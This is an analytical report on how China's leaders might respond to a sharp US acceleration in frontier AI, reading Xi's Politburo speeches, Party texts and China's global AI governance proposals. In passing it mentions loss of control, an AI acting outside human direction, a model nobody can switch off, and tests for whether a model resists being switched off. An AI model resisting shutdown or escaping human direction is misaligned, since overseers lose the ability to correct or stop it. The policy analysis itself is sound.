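# Would China race or hold back? What its leaders' words and actions on frontier AI show

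## The question and how to read Chinese official statements

Companies in the United States and China build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. China's leaders want this technology to stay under human control, and they have asked other governments to agree on rules for that purpose. They also want a leading position in AI and self-reliance, the Communist Party's aim of making key technology, above all chips and basic software, without foreign suppliers. In ordinary times Beijing can pursue all three goals, but a sharp speed-up in American AI might force it to choose between human control and the other two.

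Suppose Beijing learns that American laboratories have automated much of their research, with AI systems that propose experiments, write the code, run the tests and help build their own successors. Suppose, too, that the American lead is growing. It was already three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asked, according to R. David Edelman, a former Obama adviser, in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026).

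Xi Jinping and his colleagues could try to match the pace by putting more money, compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models) and state direction into frontier models. They would probably do this through the whole-nation system, the Party's term for directing state, company and university resources at one technological goal. Ministries would then probably steer scarce chips to a few favoured laboratories and relax the rules for them.

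China's leaders could also hold back alone, delaying or capping the country's strongest models because they thought the models dangerous, whatever the Americans did. They would most likely fear loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction and nobody can readily stop it. If a regulator halted a Chinese training run and asked Washington for nothing in return, that would be good evidence of this response.

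A more guarded course is conditional restraint, in which China would slow down or stop if the United States accepted the same limits and each side could check that the other was complying. A serious offer of this kind includes details such as a capability threshold, an inspection method and the Chinese laboratories it would bind.

Beijing could also press for international limits while catching up. Its diplomats would call for binding rules while its ministries kept funding chips and models. In a speech at the United Nations, this would sound almost the same as conditional restraint, which is much of the reason Chinese intentions are hard to judge. The difference is whether Beijing is willing to negotiate limits on its own programmes. It could also change course, calling for limits in the first month and matching the pace by the sixth.

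All this assumes that Chinese leaders would feel they had to respond to a wider American lead. Kyle Chan, a China technology specialist at Brookings, gave a reason to doubt this in the same discussion. He called the Chinese side "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices but cares less than American companies do about artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any mental task a person can. Edelman agreed that the word "race" oversimplifies, but he thought the idea of a race was more deeply built into Chinese policy than American.

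### Who decides and who speaks

The choice would fall to Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's seven top leaders. The full Politburo, which has about two dozen members including these seven, meets roughly once a month, and the state news agency Xinhua normally reports what it discussed. The Center for Strategic Translation, which publishes English versions of Party texts, notes that the Standing Committee's agendas rarely become public, so outsiders know less about its discussions, even though it is the body most likely to make the decision. Xi also has more influence than the other six members. Hart (2021), in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, points out that he chairs the Party commissions and "leading small groups" that general secretaries traditionally chaired, and that he has created several more that he also chairs.

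The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the leaders' decisions into plans, budgets and rules. Several agencies would matter in the case above:

- The Cyberspace Administration regulates online content and public AI services.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology looks after chips, telecoms and technical standards.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, steers large investments.
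- The Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service, would probably supply much of the news from American laboratories, and the Ministry of Public Security runs the police.

Each can shape what reaches the leaders and how officials carry out their orders, but none could commit China to a race or a pause.

The Foreign Ministry negotiates and speaks to the world every working day, which makes it easy to quote and overrate. State media publish what the Party wants known. Academic advisers brief leaders and meet foreign scientists, and they can often speak more freely than officials. Their views are evidence of the advice the leadership hears, but it may decide otherwise.

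How to read a statement depends on both the speaker's rank and his audience. On 13 October 2026 Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and Standing Committee member, discussed AI with foreign executives in Beijing. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), he welcomed their support for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body whose founding agreement governments signed in July 2026. Ding is one of the seven people who make the decisions, but he was speaking to guests whose investment and goodwill China wants.

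### Which texts carry most weight

Party leaders announce policy in fixed phrases called *tifa*. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, gives several signs that a phrase is a *tifa*: Party media repeat it word for word, it can be traced to a leader or a leading institution, and it appears in documents that the Party sends to its own organs. A phrase's weight depends on the document that carries it, and little on how often it occurs in a speech. This gives a rough ranking by political authority, which is different from legal force.

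| Text | Who issues it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision | The Central Committee | Sets the line for years ahead |
| Xi speech in full | Xi, often through the Party journal *Qiushi* | Explains the line and its reasons to officials |
| Readout | Usually Xinhua | Gives the official summary of a meeting |
| State Council plan | The cabinet | Assigns targets and tasks to ministries and provinces |
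| Law or regulation | The legislature, cabinet or ministries | Binds companies and citizens |
| Spokesperson's answer | Usually the Foreign Ministry | Deals with the day's question |
| Newspaper commentary | State and Party newspapers | Explains or promotes a position, or tries one out |

A Party decision takes months. For the current five-year plan, the Politburo heard opinions on the draft from inside and outside the Party in September 2025, then sent a revised text to the Central Committee, according to the Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026). The CPC Central Committee's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that 162 members and 117 alternates attended the October 2026 session, which adopted a resolution on Party discipline. Because so many people review these texts, they are good evidence of settled intentions but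 poor evidence of how the same people would react to a surprise.

Some documents don't fit a single row, such as the guidelines on advanced technology that the Party and the cabinet jointly issued on 9 October 2026. A joint text like this outranks an ordinary cabinet plan. According to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026), the two bodies sought breakthroughs in core AI technology, promised AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", and threatened to hold officials to account for major losses from blind investment.

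Law ranks low in the table because it follows the Party's line. In August 2025, for example, the Politburo studied a draft law on ethnic unity. According to the Takshashila Institution's summary, the law was meant to turn the Party's achievements in that field into national will through legislation. For a Chinese AI company, though, the law may be the text that matters most. A regulation is strong evidence of what Beijing will make its own developers do, but weaker evidence of what it would do about American developers.

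Spokespeople have a narrower job. In September 2026, after Xi's visit to the United States, American officials spoke of "superintelligence" where China speaks of artificial intelligence. Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, when asked about this, said China respected the American phrase. The answer kept a difference over wording from becoming a quarrel, but it is not a sign that the Party had adopted the idea of superintelligence.

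Newspaper commentary varies most in authority. Nectar Gan, writing in the *South China Morning Post*, describes how the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, sets the official tone through articles under well-known pseudonyms such as Ren Zhongping. The journal NOVAsia places the tabloid *Global Times* at the bottom of the official hierarchy, though foreign reporters often quote it because it is blunt. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) examined threats against Australia by Hu Xijin, then the tabloid's editor. It found that no other Chinese government body or outlet had amplified his explicit threats, and concluded that they were extremely unlikely to be an authoritative warning from Beijing. When a Chinese newspaper publishes a claim that the country must win the AI race, or must stop it, it is worth checking whether government bodies or other outlets have repeated it.

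### How a study session works

A study session is a Politburo meeting at which an outside expert lectures on one subject and Xi then sets the Party's position on it. The practice began in December 2002 under his predecessor, Hu Jintao. *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (Lu, 2007) describes how sessions were prepared under Hu. The Party's Policy Research Office picked the subject, and a ministry assembled a research team, which usually had three months to prepare the lecture. Party officials approved the text and sat through two or three full rehearsals, commenting even on the lecturers' volume and pace. The session lasted two hours, with ten minutes at the end for Hu's speech. Under Xi, according to Hart, Politburo members and Party offices propose subjects and Xi probably makes the final choice.

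So a professor is unlikely to surprise the leadership at a study session. In interviews that Lu cites, staff of the Party's General Office told Chinese reporters that the sessions do more to get policy carried out than to improve it. Outsiders study the sessions because officials across the country learn from the choice of subject what the centre cares about, and because there are few sessions. Hart counted 151 up to mid-2021, about eight a year. The official table, People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, lists only five for 2025, one of them on AI.

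Readers of Party prose also take the word order in titles and headlines as a hint about priorities, since drafters weigh every word. *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*, a translation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives an example from the AI session of 25 April 2025. The official subject was "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI, with development first. Xinhua's headline put self-reliance first, practical application second, and "healthy and orderly" development last. But one headline is weak evidence. Wang criticises analysts who draw political conclusions from word counts in a single speech, and the same caution applies to word order. A change in order from one session to the next is better evidence than the order on any one day.

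Policy follows study sessions slowly. The Politburo studied blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, in October 2019. Hart found that two agencies cited Xi's speech from that session in guidance they issued in June 2021, about twenty months later. If American research sped up over a few months, the Standing Committee might make its choice first and only then use a study session to tell the rest of the Party.

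### Signals that cost something

Any government can say that it favours safety. In a 1997 article on how states signal their interests, the political scientist James Fearon argued that a rival has reason to believe such statements only if they are costly signals. These are words or acts with consequences bad enough to deter a government that is bluffing, even if it would be believed, but not bad enough to deter one that means what it says.

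Fearon distinguished two ways of doing this. A leader ties his hands when he does something that will hurt him later if he backs down, typically by making a promise that people at home would be angry to see broken. He sinks costs when he spends something now that he cannot recover whatever happens next, as when he mobilises an army.

China's position on Taiwan clearly ties its leaders' hands. They have vowed for decades, and wrote into law in 2005, that they would use force to stop the island's formal independence. A leader who allowed independence would face a public that had long heard that promise. WAICO binds Beijing much less. Beijing has recruited other governments to this organisation for AI cooperation and would lose face with them if it openly scorned cooperation, but it could bear the embarrassment. Party leaders also control the press, so they can soften the anger at home on which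 Fearon's mechanism depends. Washington might therefore need inspections before it gave a Chinese promise of restraint much weight.

China's spending on domestic chips is an example of a sunk cost. Chan argues that American export controls are slowing Chinese laboratories now and, over the longer run, pushing policymakers to build a domestic supply. Money spent on chip plants can't be recovered if the leaders change their minds, so it is believable evidence that they mean to end their dependence on foreign suppliers. It is weaker evidence of which of the four responses they intend, because a country needs chips both to match American laboratories and for diffusion, the spread of AI through industry and public services.

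### Limits of the method

Wang describes an internal information system in which Chinese leaders debate policy and a public one in which they present the policies they have agreed on, or at least appear to have agreed on. Officials then repeat the new phrases word for word to show loyalty. If thirty ministers and governors call for "controllable" AI, they are complying with a single decision. Omissions are more informative. If officials don't repeat a phrase when expected to, analysts can infer a possible dispute, though seldom what it is about.

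Silence from Beijing in the weeks after an American breakthrough would prove very little, because readouts are edited summaries and the Party chooses when to release more. Xi's speech at a study session about the internet on 28 November 2025 appeared in *Qiushi* a year later, in the issue of 1 December 2026, according to HK01's *習近平《求是》刊文：過不了互聯網這關，就無法過長期執政這一關*. Xinhua's *Xi stresses Party self-governance to ensure CPC remains strong leadership core* (2026) shows that remarks he made to non-Party figures on 21 August 2026 came out only on 30 October, the day after the Central Committee had adopted the resolution they concerned. The official table of study sessions also omits the thirteenth session without explanation.

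Leaders also fit their message to the audience. At a meeting on the economy on 30 July 2026, the Politburo called in a single sentence for wider use of AI and a better system of AI governance, as People's Daily's *此行间·下半年经济工作部署提到人工智能，有何深意？* (2026) reported. That afternoon Xi told a study session on defence to strengthen the military use of unmanned and intelligent technology, according to CCTV News' *视频丨习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026). Less than three months later, Ding spoke of "common security" to the foreign executives. All three statements may be sincere, but any one of them alone would give a lopsided picture.

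The same word can mean different things within one official statement. In the April 2025 readout, Xi asked for "controllable" AI hardware and software, meaning a supply that foreigners could not cut off. A few paragraphs later he asked for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", this time referring to risk. An English-speaking reader looking for concern about loss of control could easily count both.

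For this question, the hardest phrases to interpret are those that join two aims. Wang notes that many *tifa* settle a conflict between priorities by committing the Party to both. "Development and security" is the most important example here, and he traces how Party leaders resisted an "integrated approach" to the pair before they endorsed it. Officials learn from such a formula that they must attend to both aims, but not which to give up if American laboratories pull ahead and China cannot have both.

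## What Xi Jinping tells the Communist Party about AI

Xi has set out the Party's position on AI at two Politburo study sessions, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. Xinhua published a long summary of each speech, and the summaries are easy to compare because the two events had the same format. Much of what he has told Party audiences since repeats or shortens the 2025 speech.

### The 2018 session

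The first session took place a little over a year after the government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set goals through 2030. Gao Wen, the Peking University professor who gave the lecture, sat on a committee that advised on carrying out the plan.

Xi told the Politburo that developing AI faster would help China "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition", according to the translation in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). He compared AI to the lead goose in a flock because he expected it to pull other industries along. He urged Chinese scientists to go into the "no man's land" beyond the existing frontier, and he wanted core AI technology to be firmly in China's hands.

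About half of the speech covered uses of AI in factories, hospitals, schools, care for the elderly, smart cities and policing. Xi turned to risk near the end, in a passage on improving people's lives. He said officials should analyse and prevent "potential risks", protect national security and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also asked for research on legal and ethical problems and for better laws, but he gave no example of what might go wrong.

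### The 2025 session, paragraph by paragraph

By April 2025, the United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips for more than two years, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just impressed people around the world with its models. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture this time. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* describes him as a pioneer who co-founded an AI institute there in 1986 and later started a national contest for self-driving vehicles.

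Xi began with China's weaknesses in AI, which he located in basic theory and core technology. He then told officials to "face disparities head-on" and redouble their efforts, according to the translation in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's translation leaves out the sentence about basic theory and core technology, but the official English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), includes it. Xi ended the paragraph by asking for better supervision of AI and for China to hold the initiative in both development and governance.

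In the next paragraph, Xi said China should "win superiority" in AI, in CSET's translation, or "secure a competitive edge", in Xinhua's. The Chinese phrase, *yingde youshi*, can mean either, so the more aggressive translation is poor evidence of a wish to dominate. He also said China had to make breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools, concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, and build a complete AI system that foreigners could not cut off.

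Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, read this as a direct response to American policy. He thought the leadership probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and increasingly believed that Washington was racing towards artificial general intelligence to gain a decisive advantage over China. He concluded that for Xi and the Politburo it was "game on for AI supremacy". The readout doesn't mention the United States, so Triolo was inferring the motive from the timing and the emphasis on chips. His inference is reasonable, but the government would also have asked for chips if it only wanted a secure supply for its factories and hospitals.

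Xi ended the paragraph by calling for AI to "lead a paradigm shift in scientific research" and speed up breakthroughs in every field.

He then listed China's strengths as plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a huge market. Companies were to lead innovation, working with universities, research institutes and users, while the state planned the computing infrastructure. Geopolitechs described this as new because China had traditionally relied on "national teams" from universities and institutes, and the top leadership had not explicitly endorsed a company-led system before.

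Xi listed intellectual property, taxes, government procurement, and access to facilities and finance as policy tools for supporting AI. He also wanted AI taught at every stage of education and researchers given better career support.

Xi turned to risk only after that, saying that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". The Chinese wording differs slightly, describing opportunities that had never existed before and risks that nobody had encountered before. Xi called for faster work on laws, rules for applications and ethical standards. He also called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

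Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, told DigiChina that this was the first time the Chinese leadership had called AI's risks unprecedented. They also found it unusual for a text at this level to give safety a whole paragraph. Ethics guidelines from 2021 and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025 already referred to similar monitoring and response mechanisms, so Xi was adding his authority to work officials had begun.

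The request for an emergency response system is the most useful part of the paragraph for judging restraint, because it implies that Xi thinks ordinary regulation may fail to prevent some AI incidents. He didn't say what kind of emergency he meant, which could be a wave of fake videos, an attack on the power grid, or a model that nobody can switch off. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo had discussed the dangers of the most advanced systems.

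In the final paragraph Xi called AI a potential "international public good". He said China should help poorer countries build up their technology and governments should soon agree on global rules and standards, but he did not offer to limit China's own models. The newsletter Sinocism read the passage as a smart response to a draft American rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI computing power. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment offered a compatible explanation, tracing the phrase "international public good" to international statements, including one that participants in the International Dialogue on AI Safety issued in Venice in 2024.

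### What changed in seven years

The table divides Xi's reported remarks by theme, based on word counts in the DigiChina and CSET translations, with the missing sentence restored from Xinhua's version. The boundaries between themes are judgement calls, so small differences mean little.

| Theme | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of AI and the overall task | 15% | 24% |
| Research, chips and other core technology | 20% | 15% |
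| Industry, public services and infrastructure | 51% | 17% |
| Talent and policy support | 7% | 19% |
| Risk, law and ethics | 7% | 12% |
| International cooperation | none | 12% |

Risk takes up a larger share of the 2025 speech, mostly because its readout is much shorter than the earlier one, at about 600 words against about 1,040. The passages on risk are almost the same length, around 75 words each. Counting characters in the Chinese text that Sinocism prints gives a similar share for 2025, about 13%. Wagner and Zhou noticed a change in wording and position more than in volume. Xi moved risk from a passage on public services to its own paragraph, and described the risks as "unprecedented" rather than "potential".

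Xi cut the long list of uses for AI, perhaps because officials no longer needed to hear what it was for. Chips, which the 2018 translation does not mention, were now his first example of a core technology. He also added the whole-nation system and international cooperation, though he had already talked about international competition in 2018.

Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed, given how different the technology had become. She noted that Zheng, the lecturer, specialized in computer vision and pattern recognition, which were not close to the areas then booming. She thought the choice of lecturer supported the impression that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest developments. She added that the leaders could hardly be unaware of generative AI, since Chinese agencies had been busy regulating it.

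### Party texts before and after the 2025 session

In July 2024, nine months before the session, the Central Committee held a full meeting, the Third Plenum, and adopted a decision on reform that included an instruction to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety", in Wagner and Zhou's translation. This short clause committed the Party to building a system of supervision, but left open which dangers the system should cover and what regulators should do when they find one.

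The next big decision was the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Xi explained the Central Committee's Recommendations for the plan to ministers and provincial leaders on 20 January 2026, and the Party journal *Qiushi* printed his speech at the end of April. The Recommendations describe a period of both strategic opportunities and risks, in which more events are hard to predict. Xi gave two examples of a changing situation, first AI and then China's shrinking and ageing population. He said AI was advancing ever faster and changing how people produce, live, learn and work, but also brought "some latent dangers". He said officials therefore had to make better use of the opportunities for development and better strengthen governance to avoid the risks.

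"Some latent dangers" is much milder than the "unprecedented risks" of nine months earlier. A speech to every minister and provincial leader was an obvious place to repeat the stronger phrase if Xi wanted it to become standard.

Xi also warned against waste in the same speech. He told officials planning infrastructure to compare costs with returns and not to build too far ahead of need. He said regions should not all rush into the same new industries or abandon their strengths in traditional ones. In the printed text, these warnings are about investment in general. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026), a second-hand press account, applies them to AI and notes that an earlier building spree had left national data centres with idle computing power. In both versions Xi's concern is money, so a province that cancels a half-empty data centre to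 save money is not showing restraint on AI, and the chips it frees may go to a stronger laboratory.

TechRadar also reported that Xi called AI "epoch-making" at his first formal meeting with ministers in 2026, and likened it to the industrial revolution and the early internet. That phrase does not appear in the *Qiushi* text of 20 January. Editors may have removed it, or Xi may have used it on another occasion, so the phrase is weaker evidence than the speech the Party chose to print.

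Ten days later the Politburo held a study session on future industries. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) describes the session's theme as using China's comparative advantages and making steady progress. According to the Chinese readout, Xi spoke of seizing the high ground in science and industry through the whole-nation system. He also called for China to get better at foreseeing where frontier technologies were heading, which Beijing would need to do if American laboratories began to automate their research.

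Xi's speeches to scientists had a more urgent tone. At a meeting on basic research in Shanghai on 30 April 2026, he said global competition in science was focusing more on the frontiers of basic research, which made original and disruptive innovation more important. On 8 July 2026 he addressed a joint gathering of China's two national academies and its main science association. In a passage quoted by the Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News*, he described the rapid rise of AI and said the situation was both urging people on and forcing them forward. The passage discusses AI's theoretical foundations and its spread through the economy but does not mention its dangers.

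The Politburo addressed AI in only a few phrases at its economic meetings that year. On 28 April it called for full implementation of AI Plus (the state programme for spreading AI through the economy), new forms of "intelligent economy" and better AI governance, as reported in Sing Tao Headline's *中央政治局籲深入整治「內捲式」競爭 全面實施AI+行動* (2026). The Xinhua readout of 30 July used the phrase "AI governance system" instead of "AI governance". The added word may point to more permanent institutions, but it is weak evidence.

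There has been little sign of another session devoted to AI since April 2025. People's Daily Online's table lists none up to the end of April 2026, and *United Daily News* still counted two such sessions after Xi spoke at an AI conference in Shanghai that July. The long passages on Party discipline that HK01 printed from October's Fifth Plenum do not mention AI.

The most detailed recent text is Xi's November 2025 speech on managing the internet, which *Qiushi* printed a year later. HK01 reports that he asked for AI regulation graded by type and level of risk, labels on AI-generated content, and action against deepfakes, data leaks and designs that encourage addiction. He also repeated an old warning that the Party cannot govern for long if it fails to master the internet. In this speech Xi named the harms he had in mind, which are threats to social order and to the Party's control of information.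 None requires a more capable model than those already on the market.

### The formula that joins development and security

Party texts call balancing the two aims *tongchou fazhan he anquan*, usually translated as "coordinate development and security". *Tongchou* means planning for several things together. *Anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so the same word applies to a faulty model, a bomb plot and a foreign embargo. DigiChina's editor warns that no single English word fits it everywhere.

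The Party also uses the phrase for subjects other than AI. At the April 2026 meeting, the Politburo included it among its general principles for the economy, well before mentioning AI. The October communiqué uses it twice, once in praise of the Politburo's work, as Xinhua's release also shows, and once among the tasks for the end of the year, followed by welfare, workplace safety and disaster prevention. Xi has used similar pairs for AI. The subject of the 2025 session included "development and supervision", and in the speech he wanted the initiative in "development and governance".

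In January 2026 Xi seemed to put security before development, telling the ministers that "security is the precondition of development" before repeating the formula. He was talking about national security as a whole, including social stability and the economy's ability to absorb shocks. Read without that context, the sentence is the strongest support in any of these speeches for expecting China to hold back. An official who feared losing control of AI could quote it in favour of a pause, but another could quote it in favour of a crash programme by arguing that a large American lead in AI was itself the threat to national security.

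### Two readings of the speeches

Singer's comments on the 2025 session illustrate the more hopeful reading, that concern about risk has become a lasting part of the Party's position. He thought Xi had acknowledged AI safety concerns more directly than ever before, with measures specific enough to suggest that regulation would soon follow. He also thought the safety movement in China was gaining influence, though its view was still a minority position in technology policy.

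The texts support the claim that the theme is lasting. Xi asked for controllable AI in 2018, the Central Committee ordered oversight in 2024, and the main statements on AI policy from then on all make some reference to governance or risk. The texts give less support to the claim that concern is growing, because the strongest language came in April 2025 and later texts either soften it or replace it with a general call for governance. Wagner and Zhou judged that the session amplified the existing position without redirecting it, which fits this record better than Singer's judgement does.

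A sceptic would say that risk always comes second to development. The order of topics supports this reading. Xi discussed research and industry before risk in both study sessions, and governance came after the promotion of AI in both economic meetings of 2026. His instructions on development are also more specific. He named chips, basic software, tax policy and procurement, but on safety he asked for systems that officials still had to design.

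Xi's order of priorities seems to depend on the danger. When AI might spread content that threatens the Party, control comes first. In the speech on the internet, control was the main subject and AI came up as something to regulate. On China's strength in the technology, Xi asks for faster progress and better rules together. In the CSET translation of the 2025 speech, he wants to "speed up" both scientific innovation and lawmaking. He also included safety in the goal of the 2025 session, which was to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction". In its clause on oversight, the Third Plenum called for safety without attaching a development target.

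Analysts also disagree about what kind of AI development Xi wants. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, told DigiChina that China believes it can win the competition with the United States by adopting AI widely, without racing towards artificial general intelligence. She pointed out that after ChatGPT appeared, the government worked on market reform and wider access to computing power and data, and did not concentrate its key resources on a few chosen companies. Her view is hard to reconcile with Triolo's description of a struggle for supremacy. The 2025 speech gives some support to both, since its headline stresses applications and its second paragraph stresses chips and winning. If Loke is right, Beijing might be slower to match an American acceleration, because it would not at first see a stronger American model as a Chinese defeat.

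### Slowing down, superintelligence and self-improving AI

None of the Party texts described here contains a call to slow AI development. Phrases such as "healthy and orderly" and "steady progress" suggest some caution about pace, and Xi tells local governments not to rush. But he puts no upper limit on what Chinese laboratories may build, and in both study sessions he wants the country to reach the frontier faster.

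Toner noted that the 2025 readout does not mention superintelligence, artificial general intelligence, language models or AI agents. Xi came a little closer to these topics in the 2018 speech, when he listed "autonomous operation" among the new features of AI, but he presented it as a technical trend and did not connect it to the risks he mentioned later.

AI that improves itself does not come up in any of them. The closest Xi comes is his instruction to use AI to transform scientific research. In April 2026 the Education Ministry and four other government bodies took that idea further in a plan for AI in education, reprinted in a university's collection of Party study materials. It calls for laboratories that automatically design experiments, carry them out and analyse the data. The plan is about science in general, but Xi wants to speed up research in "every field", and he has made no exception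 for AI research.

Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute inferred from the phrase "paradigm shift" that policymakers tacitly favoured artificial general intelligence, provided it was useful to the economy and had basic safety mechanisms. Many people assume instead that the Party would never allow an uncontrollable superhuman intelligence. Part of her evidence was that a *People's Daily* article that March had also used the phrase, in several senses. This is weak support, because writers use it for almost any large change. Her argument does show why Xi's silence on superintelligence should not count as opposition. He may not take the idea seriously, or he may discuss it only in private.

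### What the speeches can show about a future choice

A speech to the Party is mainly an instruction, so it is most useful for predicting what officials would do before they received new orders. In January 2026 Xi praised the rule that officials carry out a five-year plan once it is settled and do not change it at will. If American AI progress suddenly sped up, Chinese ministries would probably begin by pushing harder on what he has already asked for, above all chips, basic research and applications. They would also keep writing safety rules, since he has asked for those too.

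In the same speech, Xi told officials who face "external suppression and containment" to stand up and struggle, and said the Party must not promote people who shrink back when they see risk. He was speaking generally and didn't mention AI, but an ambitious official who heard this would probably find it easier to send superiors a plan for catching up in AI than one for stopping.

The Standing Committee is under much less pressure of this kind. Xi sets the Party line, and he could call another study session, bring in a lecturer on loss of control and give officials a new phrase to repeat. He has promised the Party neither a race nor a limit, so his past speeches would do little to constrain him. They also don't show how he would weigh a warning from his scientists against a report from his intelligence service that the Americans were extending their lead. If he were willing to accept limits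 in return for American ones, he would have to tell other governments, and he would be unlikely to do that in a speech to Party officials.

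## What China proposes to other governments

Since 2023 China has issued two general documents on how the world should govern AI, and in 2026 it founded an international organisation to go with them. China wants AI to stay under human control and objects to countries that keep the technology from others. Neither document limits how capable a model anyone may build.

### The 2023 Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit about China's infrastructure programme abroad. China's ambassador to the United Nations then sent it to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

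The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains eleven paragraphs of suggestions. Beijing proposes that governments test AI systems according to their level of risk. It also wants developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent with military AI.

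It is blunter about access to AI. It says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The second phrase is Beijing's usual term for American sanctions and export controls.

The Initiative also favours decisions by consensus and "a gradual approach". If American laboratories automated their research within a few months, a process that needs nearly every government's agreement would probably be too slow to affect them.

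### The Action Plan of July 2025

Premier Li Qiang announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The White House had published its own AI plan a few days earlier, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a notice from the American standards organisation ANSI. The introduction to the Chinese plan repeats the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges", which Xi had used at the Politburo study session three months before. The table summarises the plan's thirteen points, using the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025).

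| Point | Subject | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opportunities | Build digital infrastructure faster and spread AI worldwide |
| 2 | Innovation | Encourage "bold experimentation" and remove technology barriers |
| 3 | Industry | Use AI in factories, farming, health care, education and other fields |
| 4 | Infrastructure | Build more clean power, networks, data centres and computing power |
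| 5 | Open ecosystem | Form cross-border open-source communities and share documentation |
| 6 | Data | Let data flow lawfully and freely, and protect privacy |
| 7 | Energy | Set energy and water standards and develop low-power chips |
| 8 | Standards | Hold more talks among national and international standards bodies |
| 9 | Public sector | Use reliable AI in public services and check its safety regularly |
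| 10 | Safety | Assess risks, test systems and prepare for emergencies |
| 11 | United Nations | Make the UN the main channel and support its two new AI bodies |
| 12 | Developing countries | Help them with infrastructure, laboratories, training and data |
| 13 | Participation | Bring companies, researchers and officials together |

Safety is the tenth of the thirteen points, but the longest. Governments would first assess the risks of AI and work out measures against each, aiming for a safety framework that most countries recognise. They would sort AI systems into categories and tiers for different treatment, and build a system for testing them. They would also share information about threats and prepare an emergency response. The rest of the point covers data security, secure development standards, research to make AI easier to interpret, and ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse.

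Some of this would be useful if the United States accelerated its AI development. If American and Chinese laboratories used the same test for whether a model resists being switched off, each side could understand the other's warnings. But the drafters did not specify who would run the tests, which results should cause alarm, or what a laboratory would have to do if its model failed.

Beijing wants wide sharing of open-source models and software, which anyone can download, run and change, and it also wants technical safety guidelines for them. It limits the sharing to "non-sensitive technology resources", so a government could still hold back whatever it considered sensitive. Open source makes later restraint harder, because a developer who finds a published model dangerous can't recall the copies.

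On compute, Beijing wants faster construction and a single set of technical standards. It also wants the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America to get help using AI and developing their own. The plan calls for more data centres but contains no instruction to track what companies train in them.

### Requests, commitments and omissions

Most of the Action Plan's sentences begin with "we need to", "we support" or "we encourage". Its thirteen points never mention China and contain no budget, deadline or penalty. The closest thing to a Chinese commitment is in point 12, where the Action Plan encourages "leading countries in AI" to set up joint laboratories, training programmes and platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. China surely counts itself among the leading countries, but it would not break a promise if it did very little of this.

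In July 2026 China's planning commission and other departments added detail on the development side with a plan for international AI cooperation, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The plan covers eight areas, including data, access to computing power, open source and training.

Four measures that would matter most for restraint are missing from the Action Plan:

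- **Training limits** would cap the computing power that goes into a new model, or the abilities it may have.
- **Compute reporting** would oblige laboratories to tell a government or an international body about their largest training runs.
- **Verification** would let outsiders check, through inspections or technical monitoring, that a country was keeping to the rules.
- **A pause** would stop development when a test or an accident showed that a model was too dangerous.

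Mutual recognition of safety assessments comes closest to verification, since it requires one country to trust another's tests. But the drafters listed it as a way to help developing countries, and Washington couldn't use it to find out whether a Chinese laboratory was secretly training a stronger model.

These omissions don't mean Beijing would refuse such limits. The plan was addressed to the whole world, and most governments have no frontier laboratories to limit. If Chinese leaders wanted a deal on training runs, they would probably take it to Washington first. Still, the plan isn't an offer of conditional restraint, because it has none of the details such an offer would need.

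### Ding at Davos and Xi in Shanghai

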